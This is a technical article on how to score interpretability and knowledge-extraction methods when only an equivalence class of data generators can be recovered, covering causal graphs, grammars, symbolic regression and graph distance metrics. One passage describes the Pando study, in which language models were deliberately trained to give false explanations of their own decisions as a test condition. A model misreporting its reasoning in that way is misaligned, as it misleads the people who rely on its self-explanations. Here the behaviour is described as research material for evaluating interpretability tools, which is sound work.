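# Scoring knowledge extraction when only an equivalence class of generators can be recovered

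## Testbeds with a known generator, and why the exact generator may be out of reach

Knowledge extraction is the attempt to learn about the world by examining the inside of a trained machine-learning model. For example, a neural network that predicts protein structures better than any tool scientists have designed has presumably picked up regularities that nobody has written down, and an extraction method would try to state them in human terms. It is hard to tell whether a method succeeds on a real problem, because researchers don't already know the right answer. They therefore test methods on artificial data, which they generate with a process they built themselves, and check whether the method finds that process. But often several processes produce exactly the same data, and then no method can identify which one the researchers used.

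### Microscope AI and the need for a check

In AI safety, learning from a model's internals is called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post that gives Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views. At the time, Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The name comes from Nick Cammarata, and Olah has credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with deeply influencing the idea.

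The proposal is to train a predictive model on a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and base decisions on the findings. Unlike an agent, the model takes no actions in the world. A microscope also differs from a tool or an oracle, which is valued for its output. The microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, rather than translations. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and he ranked the proposal last of four ways in which interpretability might help with safety. Scientists have nevertheless taken it up. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists uses ranging from chess to cell biology, and *Glyph* (2026) applies the approach to clinical data.

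Learning about the world from a model works only if the model has learned something true and the interpretability method extracts it correctly. Extraction errors can be hard to spot, because a wrong account of what a network has learned about a disease may look as plausible as a right one. Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as the third step in reverse-engineering a network, after breaking it into parts and describing what the parts do, and they call for more robust validation methods.

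*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a suitable check, the auditing game, in which one researcher alters a network and so knows the right answer. The alteration might make the network classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher then has to identify the alteration from the network alone, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors.

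### The testbed in three steps

A testbed applies the same principle to the whole source of the training data. Its designers proceed as follows:

1. They choose a generator, such as a causal model, a grammar or an automaton (an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads or writes symbols).
2. They train a model on data from that generator.
3. They run an extractor, meaning any method that takes the trained model and returns a description of the generator, and compare the description with the generator they chose.

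Extractors predate the current interest in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Giles, Omlin and others worked in the 1990s with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one symbol at a time. They sorted a network's internal states into discrete groups and modelled its decisions as a finite-state automaton.

A more recent testbed shows all three steps. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) chose a causal graph whose arrows connect positions in a sequence of symbols. For each training sequence, they drew a new table of transition probabilities and used it to generate each symbol from the symbol at its parent position. The graph was the same for every sequence but was not given explicitly in the data. They trained a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models)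 to predict the symbol that follows the last one. One block of weights in the first attention layer, which governs how much each position draws on each earlier position, converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, a grid that marks every arrow.

For tree-shaped graphs, Nichani and colleagues also proved why this happens in a simplified transformer. The gradient that adjusts those weights encodes the mutual information between pairs of positions, which measures how much knowing the symbol at one position reduces uncertainty about the symbol at the other. The gradient's largest entries correspond to the arrows of the graph.

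With a result like this, the designers can compare the extracted graph with the true one and count the errors. But the directions of the arrows came from the set-up, because mutual information is symmetric and can't show which of two symbols is the parent. Nichani and colleagues allowed arrows only from earlier to later positions, and the attention layer in their transformer draws on no later position. If the order of the variables had carried no information, the true graph would have contained details that could not be determined from the data.

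The information about the generator that can reach the model therefore matters as much as what the designers wrote down. This information is called the evidence regime, and it consists of the data distribution, any interventions, the ordering, the labels and the format. At one extreme, the evidence states the generator outright. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) stated the arrows of each graph in words, in premises such as "X causes Y", and trained a model to answer questions about them. That experiment tests whether a model can apply causal rules, since there is no hidden graph to recover.

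### Three variables and four graphs

Three variables, A, B and C, are enough to show how a generator can be out of reach. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) connects variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation and a noise term for each variable. In the formal definition of an SCM in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), background conditions vary at random and determine the remaining variables.

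Take the chain A → B → C with these equations, where the three noise terms ε are independent and follow the standard normal distribution:

A = ε₁
B = 0.6A + 0.8ε₂
C = 0.6B + 0.8ε₃

Each variable has variance 1. The correlation between A and B is 0.6, the correlation between B and C is also 0.6, and the correlation between A and C is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Once B is known, A gives no further information about C. The reversed chain, which starts from C and computes B from C and A from B with the same coefficients, gives the same three correlations. So does the fork A ← B → C, which starts from B and computes A and C from it. For normal variables with mean zero and variance 1, the correlations fix the whole distribution, so the three generators produce statistically identical data and a larger dataset cannot distinguish them.

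The coincidence does not depend on the numbers. The rules of probability allow the same joint distribution to be written in the order of any of the three graphs:

P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b) = P(c) P(b|c) P(a|b) = P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b)

In the collider A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent causes of B, so their correlation is 0. They become dependent once B is known. If B = 0.6A + 0.6C plus enough noise to bring its variance to 1, the partial correlation of A and C given B is about −0.56. When B is high, a low A makes a high C more likely.

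| Graph | A and C while B is unknown | A and C once B is known | What changes when someone sets B from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | dependent | independent | C |
| A ← B ← C | dependent | independent | A |
| A ← B → C | dependent | independent | A and C |
| A → B ← C | independent | dependent | neither |

DAGs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) traces this notion to work by Verma and Pearl and by Geiger and colleagues in 1990. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (2009) restates the result that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, in either direction, and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is unshielded when no arrow joins its two causes. Both chains and the fork connect A with B and B with C and have no colliders,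 so they are equivalent. The fourth graph connects the same pairs but has an unshielded collider at B, so it is not equivalent to the other three.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, represents a class of equivalent DAGs. It has an arrow where the edge points the same way in every member of the class, and an undirected edge where the direction varies. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) use the same three-variable example in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. The chains and the fork share the CPDAG A — B — C, while the collider is alone in its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrows.

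*D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) defines the problem of identifiability as whether a graph can be uniquely identified. The term also applies to single properties of a generator. For example, with data from the chain A → B → C, the conditional independences show that no arrow joins A and C directly and that B is not a collider, but they do not show whether A causes C.

Suppose the designers used the chain and the extractor returns the fork. One arrow differs from the answer key, but the extractor has made no mistake about the data, because both graphs imply the same independences. If the designers had picked among the two chains and the fork at random, no extractor working from the independences alone could name their choice more than a third of the time on average. A higher rate would mean that the extractor had inferred the directions from something else, perhaps the order in which the data listed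 the variables. Some extractors therefore aim to recover only the equivalence class. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) treats a transformer's attention matrix as a source of correlations and proves, under an assumption about what the deepest layer learns, that the true graph belongs to the equivalence class its method returns.

### What changes the class

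The size of the class depends on the kind of evidence available, and the simplest way to shrink it is to intervene. Intervening on B means setting its value from outside, which removes the arrows into B and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that this need not involve human action, since any suitably external cause will do. Intervening on B separates all four graphs, which observation sorts into only two groups. As the last column of the table shows, C responds in one chain, A in the other, both in the fork, and neither in the collider.

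Restrictions on the equations can also make the graph identifiable. *D'ya like DAGs?* cites results showing this for linear equations with noise that is not normally distributed, and for nonlinear equations with additive noise. The factorisations above still hold in these cases, but the reversed version no longer has the permitted form. If the noise in the example were uniform instead of normal, a linear equation for A in terms of B would leave a remainder that depends on B, which is not allowed in a causal model with independent noise terms. So a Markov equivalence class is the right equivalence class only when there is no evidence beyond the independences.

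Designers can also add to this problem by accident. Reading a graph off the independences requires assuming that every independence in the data follows from the graph, which is called faithfulness. Averin and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. In the letters used here, their example adds an arrow from A to C to the chain, with B = αA + ε₂ and C = βB − αβA + ε₃. The two paths from A to C cancel, which leaves C = βε₂ + ε₃, so A and C are independent even though A is a direct cause of C. The independences are now exactly those of the collider A → B ← C, so an extractor that reasons correctly from them returns a graph with one arrow missing and another reversed. A second assumption, causal sufficiency, is that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Whether these assumptions hold is an open question in real science, but testbed designers can check both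 before they train anything.

### A small grammar

Language-like data raise the same difficulty. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that expand hidden symbols into sequences of other symbols, until only visible ones remain. The hidden symbols are nonterminals and the visible ones terminals, and the record of which rule produced what forms a tree with the text at its leaves, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains. A probability for each rule turns the grammar into a source of random text. Here is a small one, in which every alternative is equally likely:

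S → N P
P → V N
N → dogs or cats
V → chase or see

The start symbol S becomes N P, then N V N, and then a sentence such as "dogs chase cats". The grammar produces eight sentences, each with probability 1/8, and none of them contains the symbols S, P, N or V. Different grammars can produce the same text. Replacing the rules for S and P with S → Q N and Q → N V gives the same eight sentences with the same probabilities, but groups the verb with the first noun instead of the second.

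Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much harder grammars, seven levels deep, with strings of up to 729 symbols. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on the strings alone, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen quantity from a model's internal activations, to identify the nonterminals each symbol came from. On their hardest grammar, the probe's accuracy was 100% at the level closest to the text and 86% at the level closest to the root. On an untrained network, its accuracy was between 45% and 71%.

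The result is strong evidence that the trained network encodes the grammar's hidden structure, but two design choices limit what it shows about extraction. The probe's labels came from the designers' own trees, so the probe locates a known structure rather than proposing one. To get the cleanest result, Allen-Zhu and Li also selected grammars with what they call a "canonical representation", which keeps much of the ambiguity out of the main experiment.

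### The generator and the mechanism

Asking what a model has learned combines two questions: which generator made the data, and which mechanism (the computation that turns input into a prediction) the trained model uses. The answers can differ even when the model predicts very well.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer on the sequences of positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet. Its force predictions were poor, and a search for a formula that fitted them produced a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed with the slice of data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had assembled piecemeal heuristics. The evidence is somewhat indirect,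 since the forces come from the model after further training, but the generator was Newtonian and there was no sign that the model used Newton's law.

A model can predict positions well without computing force, because Kepler's ellipses predict them almost perfectly and don't involve force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that context length, meaning how many past positions the transformer can use, controls which world model it learns, and that simple built-in preferences such as spatial smoothness help it towards the Newtonian one. Even a model that has the right grammar or law can implement it in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li count exponentially many versions of the standard parsing algorithm for their grammars, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several circuits can explain the same behaviour of one network.

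An answer key made from the generator can produce both false failures and false passes if someone uses it to judge whether an extractor found the model's mechanism. An extractor that described the orbit model's heuristics perfectly would fail when scored against Newton's law. An extractor biased toward inverse-square laws might return Newton's law from the same model and pass, although the model did not use it. Users of microscope AI need to learn about the generator, because they want to understand planets or proteins and care about the network only as a means. In a passage that Hubinger quotes, Olah argues that understanding a model also means understanding the data it works on. The orbit model is a hard case for that hope because a full understanding of it might yield only a set of rules that fit the orbits, not a law of gravitation.

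## Writing the success criterion before running the test

Testbed designers know which generator they used, but that does not settle which answers they should accept. If they decide only after seeing an extractor's output, they may excuse a wrong answer or reject one that was as good as the evidence allowed. They can avoid both mistakes by fixing the criterion before they train the model:

1. List the candidate generators, meaning every generator that the designers might use.
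2. State the evidence regime, including the order, format and labels of the data and any interventions.
3. Group the candidates into equivalence classes. Two generators are equivalent if they give the model the same training distribution.
4. Choose a canonical form that is the same for all members of a class and different for different classes.
5. Define success as returning the class that contains the true generator.
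6. Define partial credit for answers that are partly right.

Let P(g) be the distribution of everything that reaches the model when the designers use generator g. Generators g and h are equivalent exactly when P(g) = P(h). A canonical form is a function c for which c(g) = c(h) exactly when g and h are equivalent. An extractor succeeds if its answer has the same canonical form as the true generator.

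For the variables A, B and C, the candidates might be all 25 DAGs on three variables, with linear equations and normal noise. The evidence regime might be a table of observations with its columns in random order. The 25 graphs fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes, the largest of which holds the six graphs that connect every pair. The canonical form is the CPDAG. A list of connected pairs would be too coarse because it does not distinguish the chain from the collider.

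Step 3 applies to complete generators, including their coefficients, because a graph alone produces no data. With linear equations and normal noise, any member of a Markov equivalence class can produce the same distribution as any other member, but only if the designers choose suitable coefficients. For example, if they give every variable the same amount of noise, variances tend to grow along the arrows, so the scale of the variables gives some evidence of the directions. It is safer to draw one generator, compute its distribution, then pick a member of its class at random and solve for the coefficients that reproduce that distribution.

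### The limit on exact recovery

The limit of one third for the two chains and the fork extends to classes of any size. If k generators yield the same training distribution, no extractor can name the one the designers used more than 1/k of the time, averaged over the k generators.

The proof uses the fact that the trained model depends only on the dataset and the random seed. The dataset has the same distribution under all k generators, and the seed is independent of the generator, so the trained model also has the same distribution under all k. The probability qᵢ that the extractor returns gᵢ is therefore the same whichever generator the designers used. The extractor returns one answer per model, so q₁ + … + qₖ is at most 1. When the true generator is gᵢ, the exact-match rate is qᵢ, so the average rate over the k generators is (q₁ + … + qₖ)/k, which is at most 1/k.

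Access to the model's weights and activations (white-box access) does not change the result. The proof allows the extractor to compute anything from the model, including gradients and responses to new inputs. Its only assumption is that nothing except the training data links the model or the extractor to the designers' choice. A variable order or file format that revealed the choice would violate this assumption.

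In practice, two generators may produce data that differ too little for the model to learn the difference. If the k distributions over trained models all lie within δ of some common distribution, meaning no event's probability differs by more than δ, the average exact-match rate is at most 1/k + δ, so the bound weakens gradually as δ grows.

If the designers draw uniformly from the 25 graphs and match the coefficients as described, an extractor that always finds the right class will score 100% on class recovery but at most 44% on exact match, because the best possible exact-match rate is the number of classes divided by the number of graphs (11/25). *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) makes the same point about causal discovery from observational data, where even an oracle's expected score against a single true graph varies with the size of the equivalence class. *Lower Bounds on the Size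 of Markov Equivalence Classes* proves exponential lower bounds on the average class size for random graphs that allow hidden common causes and for those that allow feedback loops.

The bound applies to an average, so a single test proves little. An extractor that always returns A → B → C gets a perfect score if the designers always use that chain. The designers should train many models and choose the generator for each at random from the class. With a class of three and 30 models, an extractor without outside help would name the exact generator 16 or more times in fewer than 2% of experiments, so a result like that should prompt a search for a leak.

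### What a preference for simple generators can add

An extractor could choose among generators that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, as scientists do with theories, but this helps only if the designers' sampling favours the same simple generators. Suppose the designers use member gᵢ of the class with probability pᵢ, and the extractor names it with probability qᵢ. The exact-match rate is then p₁q₁ + … + pₖqₖ, which can't exceed the largest of the pᵢ. An extractor reaches that maximum by always naming the member that the designers use most often.

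A grammar might generate eight sentences with the rules S → N P and P → V N. Replacing the second rule with P → R and R → V N adds a symbol and a rule but leaves the sentences unchanged. If the designers use the two versions equally often, an extractor that favors short grammars is right half the time. If they use the short version three times out of four, the extractor scores 75%, but the 25 points above chance come from the designers and the extractor both favoring short grammars, not from information in the model. Favoring short grammars doesn't help choose between the original rules and the alternatives S → Q N and Q → N V, which are exactly as long.

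A preference inside the model is no better. Training may well push a network towards simple solutions, but it does so in the same way whichever of the k generators produced the data, so the proof still holds.

Simplicity has two legitimate uses. One is as a convention for choosing a canonical form, such as the shortest grammar in the class with some rule for breaking ties. The other is to choose between non-equivalent generators that a small dataset has not yet separated. More data from the same evidence regime could show that the second kind of choice was wrong, but it could never correct a choice within a class.

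### Overclaiming and underclaiming

An extractor overclaims when it asserts something that the evidence doesn't determine, such as the direction of the edge between A and B when the true graph is a chain. It underclaims when it leaves undetermined something that the evidence does determine, for example by returning A — B — C when the true graph is the collider. A good score penalises both errors, so that it favours neither extractors that guess nor extractors that never give a definite answer.

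An extractor's score should also stay the same if the designers replace their generator with an equivalent one, or if the extractor returns one member of the true class instead of another. Ordinary scores against the true DAG do not meet this requirement. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) calls their results distorted, because graphs in the correct class generally do not receive the best possible value.

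*Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (2019) takes the opposing view and scores against the DAG, because a DAG carries more information than a CPDAG and practitioners tend to prefer DAGs. It accepts that equivalent DAGs produce indistinguishable data. Practitioners may well need the DAG, but if the evidence regime does not determine it, an extractor can get the undetermined edge directions right only by luck or through a leak, and the score should not reward either.

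For partial credit, designers can break the canonical form into separate questions and allow "open" as an answer. In a graph, there is one question for each pair of variables, and the possible answers are no edge, an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or an edge of open direction. In the small grammar, one question is whether the verb groups with the first noun or the second, and the correct answer is "open". *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) applies the same principle to causal effects. It treats "this effect cannot be determined" as a claim and checks it against the true graph like any other.

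Designers also have to decide how much each mistake costs, and existing scores differ:

- *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) counts one error whenever an edge is directed in one graph and undirected in the other, so overclaiming and underclaiming cost the same.
- *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) charges 1/4 for overclaiming a direction, 1/5 for underclaiming one, 1/3 for reversing an arrow and 1 for inventing an arrow.
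- *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) charges 1 for a definite error of direction and 0.5 for a mismatch that involves uncertainty.

These weights reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do to someone relying on the graph, so they can't be estimated from the data. Designers who set them after seeing the results can change which extractor scores higher. Reporting the raw counts of overclaims and underclaims is also sensible, because readers can then apply their own weights.

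### Nearest member, farthest member and canonical form

Designers could measure an answer's distance to the nearest member of the true class, to the farthest member, or to the canonical form. The table compares these options for a true class containing the two chains and the fork. Each missing, extra or differently directed edge counts as one error. For the undirected answer, the first two columns give the smallest and largest distances between any graph it represents and any member of the true class.

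| Answer | Nearest member | Farthest member | Canonical forms, after converting the answer | Canonical form, answer left as it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A — B — C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A → B → C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ← B → C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A → B ← C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance to the nearest member is 0 for every answer in the correct class, but it does not penalise overclaiming. Henckel and colleagues describe a related practice that does not penalise underclaiming either. Before comparing a CPDAG with the true DAG, some researchers correctly orient each undirected edge that has a matching edge in the true graph. Under that rule, A — B — C gets a perfect score when the truth is the collider A → B ← C.

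The distance to the farthest member is worse. It scores the ideal answer, A — B — C, the same as the collider, which implies the wrong independences. It also scores the chain and the fork differently, although both belong to the true class.

The distance between canonical forms distinguishes the right equivalence class from a wrong one. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) converts both the answer and the true graph to CPDAGs before measuring this distance. Conversion is fair when the extractor can return only DAGs, since its answer can stand for the whole class, but it is too lenient when the extractor could have left an edge undirected and gave it a direction anyway. Without conversion, the score penalizes that overclaim, but the chain then scores no better than the collider. The best course is to report the distance after conversion along with a separate count of overclaimed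 directions.

Henckel and colleagues recommend converting the true DAG to a CPDAG before measuring the distance. They show that, by their distance, the correct CPDAG can be farther from the true DAG than a CPDAG for the wrong class is. They also object to going through the members of the class one by one, because the number of members can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

A drawback of the canonical form is that one wrong edge can change several others. Suppose the truth is the collider A → B ← C and the answer adds an arrow from A to C. The two DAGs differ by one edge, but their CPDAGs differ in three places, because all three variables are now connected to each other and the answer's CPDAG leaves every direction open. The larger number is defensible, since someone who believed the extra arrow would have to conclude that the data cannot determine any of the directions. Designers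 should still expect such jumps, and it is useful to report the number of wrongly connected pairs as well.

### Formulas in SRBench

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, has long faced the problem of equivalent answers. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) tested 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems, some of which had a known formula. Its benchmark, SRBench, has become the field's standard, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). The 2025 edition includes 25 methods, as listed on Cava Lab's *SRBench* page.

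SRBench counts a proposed formula as a solution if either its difference from the true formula or its ratio to the true formula simplifies to a constant. It does the simplification with SymPy, a computer algebra program. This criterion accepts v₁/(2 + 2v₂) for v₁/(2(1 + v₂)), which is the same function written differently.

As an equivalence rule, it is too generous in one respect, because it accepts near misses that the data can rule out. A formula that is off by a constant or a scale factor predicts different values. The rule also fails to sort formulas into classes. The formula x counts as a solution for x + 1 because they differ by a constant, and x + 1 counts for 2x + 2 because their ratio is constant. But x does not count for 2x + 2, so no canonical form can reproduce the rule.

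In practice the rule is also too strict, because SymPy misses some equivalences. One example in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) is a formula with v₄² − v₅² in its denominator and the same formula with that term factored into (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅). Martinek instead uses a list of acceptable forms for each problem, which people extend whenever a search finds a new one. If a candidate fits the test data almost perfectly, the program simplifies it, rounds its constants to five significant digits and looks for it on the list. Forms on the list may use at most 20% more operators and operands than the reference formula, so this definition of success includes a preference for simplicity, stated in advance.

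With these lists, the program SymbolicRegression.jl had a rediscovery rate of 44.7% on a set of physics formulas, compared with 26.7% in earlier work. Martinek also changed other settings, including the maximum formula length, so the new scoring does not account for the whole difference.

The criterion should also include the evidence regime, because whether two expressions are equivalent can depend on the range of inputs. For example, one of the lists accepts √v₂ · √(v₁/v₃) in place of √(v₁v₂/v₃). The two agree when all three variables are positive, but if v₁ and v₂ are negative and v₃ is positive, only the second is defined in real numbers.

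### Decision trees in Pando

Another way to handle equivalent answers is to score what an answer predicts and ignore how it is written. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted decision trees in language models and tested whether interpretability tools helped predict the models' decisions. This follows Sharkey and colleagues' proposed standard that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

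Each planted tree answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields like brand and price. A tree of depth d uses d of the fields, with d between 1 and 4. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2-2B-instruct, on 100,000 examples for each tree and kept models that were more than 95% accurate. They made 720 in all. A third learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and a third learned no explanation.

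The extractor received ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. The score was the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicted correctly. Two trees that make the same decisions get the same score, even if one tests the brand first and the other tests the price first.

| Information or method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
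|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest known example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and relevance patching, a modified version of gradients, both gave modest but consistent gains. Circuit tracing, which maps the paths by which internal features influence the output, did not reliably help. When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, prompting it for them worked better than any tool.

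The prediction score misses some errors. It doesn't fall when a rule mentions an irrelevant field that never changes the decision, and it falls only a little when a price threshold is slightly wrong and few cars are priced near it. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored which fields the rule named, using F1, which falls with both wrong and missing fields. They defined the correct fields by behaviour too, counting a field if changing its value altered the model's output more than 1% of the time. Without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%, a much larger gain than in prediction. The tool often revealed which fields mattered but not the exact thresholds.

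Pando also builds in a preference for simplicity. It prompts GPT-5.1 to "Use Occam's Razor", and its planted trees use at most four of the ten fields, so the extractor and the designers favour the same kind of rule. The vote among decision trees makes this assumption explicit. It generates 200,000 trees of depth 1 to 4, discards those that contradict the ten known decisions, and combines the predictions of the rest by voting. Without looking inside the model, this method predicts about 12 points better than copying the nearest known example. The preference for simplicity can improve predictions here because many non-equivalent trees fit the ten decisions but disagree about other inputs.

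White-box tools can help for a similar reason. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding a tool's output W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information between W and the model's decision, given the input, the known decisions and any explanation. After ten decisions, much of the model's behaviour is still unknown, and the weights contain the missing information. If the extractor already knew every decision, I would be zero and the tool could not improve the score. Choosing among equivalent generators is harder, because the weights never contained the information needed to tell them apart.

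## Scoring recovered causal graphs

For causal graphs, researchers have developed a canonical form and several measures of how far an answer is from the truth. The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on an answer. For example, suppose the designers use the chain A → B → C → D with linear equations and normal noise, where each variable has a variance of 1 and each pair of neighbours has a correlation of 0.6. The model receives only observations, and the column order carries no information.

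### From a DAG to its CPDAG

Three steps turn a DAG into the CPDAG of its class:

1. Replace every arrow with an undirected edge. The result is the graph's skeleton.
2. Put back the arrows of every unshielded collider in the DAG (X → Y ← Z with no edge between X and Z).
3. Apply the orientation rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995 until none of them adds an arrow.

Meek's rules find the edges whose direction follows from the arrows already in place:

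- If X → Y — Z and no edge joins X and Z, then Y → Z. The opposite direction would create an unshielded collider that the DAG does not have.
- If X → Y → Z and X — Z, then X → Z. The opposite direction would close a loop.
- If X has undirected edges to Y, Z and W, with Y → W ← Z and no edge between Y and Z, then X → W. With W → X, avoiding loops would require Y → X and Z → X, which would make a new unshielded collider at X.

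Designers need a fourth rule only when they know some directions from another source, such as the order of events.

The chain has no colliders, so step 2 restores no arrows and the rules have nothing to work from. Its CPDAG is A — B — C — D. Listing the possibilities confirms this. The three edges can point in eight combinations of directions, and four of these have no collider, one for each choice of the root (the variable with no causes):

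- A → B → C → D
- A ← B → C → D
- A ← B ← C → D
- A ← B ← C ← D

The other four combinations have a collider at B or C and belong to different classes. For example, A → B → C ← D has an unshielded collider at C, so its CPDAG is A — B → C ← D. The edge between A and B stays undirected because neither direction creates a collider at B. If a fifth variable E were connected only to C, Meek's first rule would orient that edge as C → E.

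### A refuted answer with a good score

Suppose one extractor returns the reversed chain, D → C → B → A, and another returns A → B → C ← D. The reversed chain is in the true equivalence class, so no amount of data could count against it. The second graph, where C is a collider, implies that D is independent of A and B. In the data, the correlation between B and D is 0.36 and the correlation between A and D is about 0.22, so a few hundred rows are enough to refute that graph.

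The usual score, structural Hamming distance (SHD), gives the opposite ranking. It counts the pairs of variables whose edge differs between the two graphs, in presence or direction. The reversed chain is at distance 3 from the true DAG, because all three arrows point the wrong way, and the collider answer is at distance 1. Computing SHD between CPDAGs instead gives 0 for the reversed chain and 2 for the collider answer, whose edges B → C and C ← D should both be undirected.

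SHD is popular partly because it takes only a few lines of code and works for any type of graph. In a survey of 137 papers on learning graphs from data, *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* counted 29 that reported SHD and 47 that reported some other count of structural differences. Half of the papers (69) used only one kind of evaluation.

Precision and recall separate two errors that SHD adds together. If TP is the number of correct edges in the answer, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of true edges that the answer lacks, then

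precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Both answers have perfect precision and recall on the skeleton. Counting arrows against the true DAG gives 0% for the reversed chain and 67% for the collider answer, the same misleading ranking as SHD. The collider answer's CPDAG is A — B → C ← D, and both of its arrows are false against the true CPDAG, so its arrow precision is 0%. Arrow recall is undefined because the true CPDAG has no arrows. Undirected edges need a separate count, and the collider answer recovers one of the three.

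It also helps to report how many edges the extractor oriented. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) reports this for the PC algorithm, a standard method that builds a CPDAG from independence tests. On one dataset, PC oriented 88% of the edges it found, and 24% of those arrows were correct. On another, it oriented 28%, and 2% of the arrows were correct. The reference in both cases was a DAG, so these percentages may include directions that the observations did not determine.

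### Distances based on causal effects

People often use a causal graph to predict, from observations alone, what would happen if someone set a variable T to the value t. One recipe is parent adjustment, which compares cases with the same values of T's direct causes and then averages over those values:

P(y | do(t)) = Σₚ P(y | t, p) P(p)

Here do(t) stands for the intervention, and p runs over the possible values of T's parents in the graph. If Y is a parent of T, the recipe treats T as having no effect on Y.

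The structural intervention distance (SID), which Peters and Bühlmann introduced in 2015, counts the ordered pairs (T, Y) for which this recipe gives a wrong result when applied to the extracted graph. Four variables make 12 ordered pairs. In the collider answer, D has no parents, so the recipe counts D's correlations with A, B and C as effects of D, which gives three errors. D is also a parent of C in that graph, so the recipe gives C no effect on D, which is a fourth error. For the reversed chain, all 12 results are wrong.

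SID between DAGs is zero exactly when the answer contains every true arrow, even if it also contains extra ones. A graph that connects every pair of variables in the right causal order therefore scores perfectly against the chain. Adjusting for unnecessary variables still gives the right effect here, but such a graph would be useless to someone who wanted to know which variables influence each other directly.

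The adjustment identification distance (AID) of Henckel and colleagues extends the idea to other recipes and to CPDAGs. It needs a strategy, which derives a formula for each effect from the extracted graph, and a verifier, which checks that formula in the true graph:

AID = Σ 1[the formula for the effect of T on Y is wrong in the true graph]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With parent adjustment, AID between two DAGs equals SID. A second strategy adjusts for all of T's ancestors, and the resulting distance is zero exactly when the answer respects the true causal order. A third uses the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimates. The collider answer has four errors with parent or ancestor adjustment and six with the third strategy. Two of the six concern the effects of A and B on C, where the third strategy adjusts for D although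 D is really an effect of C.

Some effects have no formula in a CPDAG. For these, the strategy returns "not identifiable", and the verifier checks that answer too. The effect of T on Y is not identifiable exactly when some path that could be directed from T to Y starts with an undirected edge. In A — B — C — D, none of the 12 effects is identifiable. The reversed chain has the same CPDAG, so its distance falls from 12 to 0. The CPDAG of the collider answer wrongly implies that nine effects are identifiable.

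These distances are practical for large graphs. The original algorithm for SID takes time proportional to p⁴ log p for p variables. Henckel and colleagues reduced this to p² for graphs with few edges and p³ for dense ones. Their distance for the most precise set takes time at most proportional to p⁴.

### Distances based on independences

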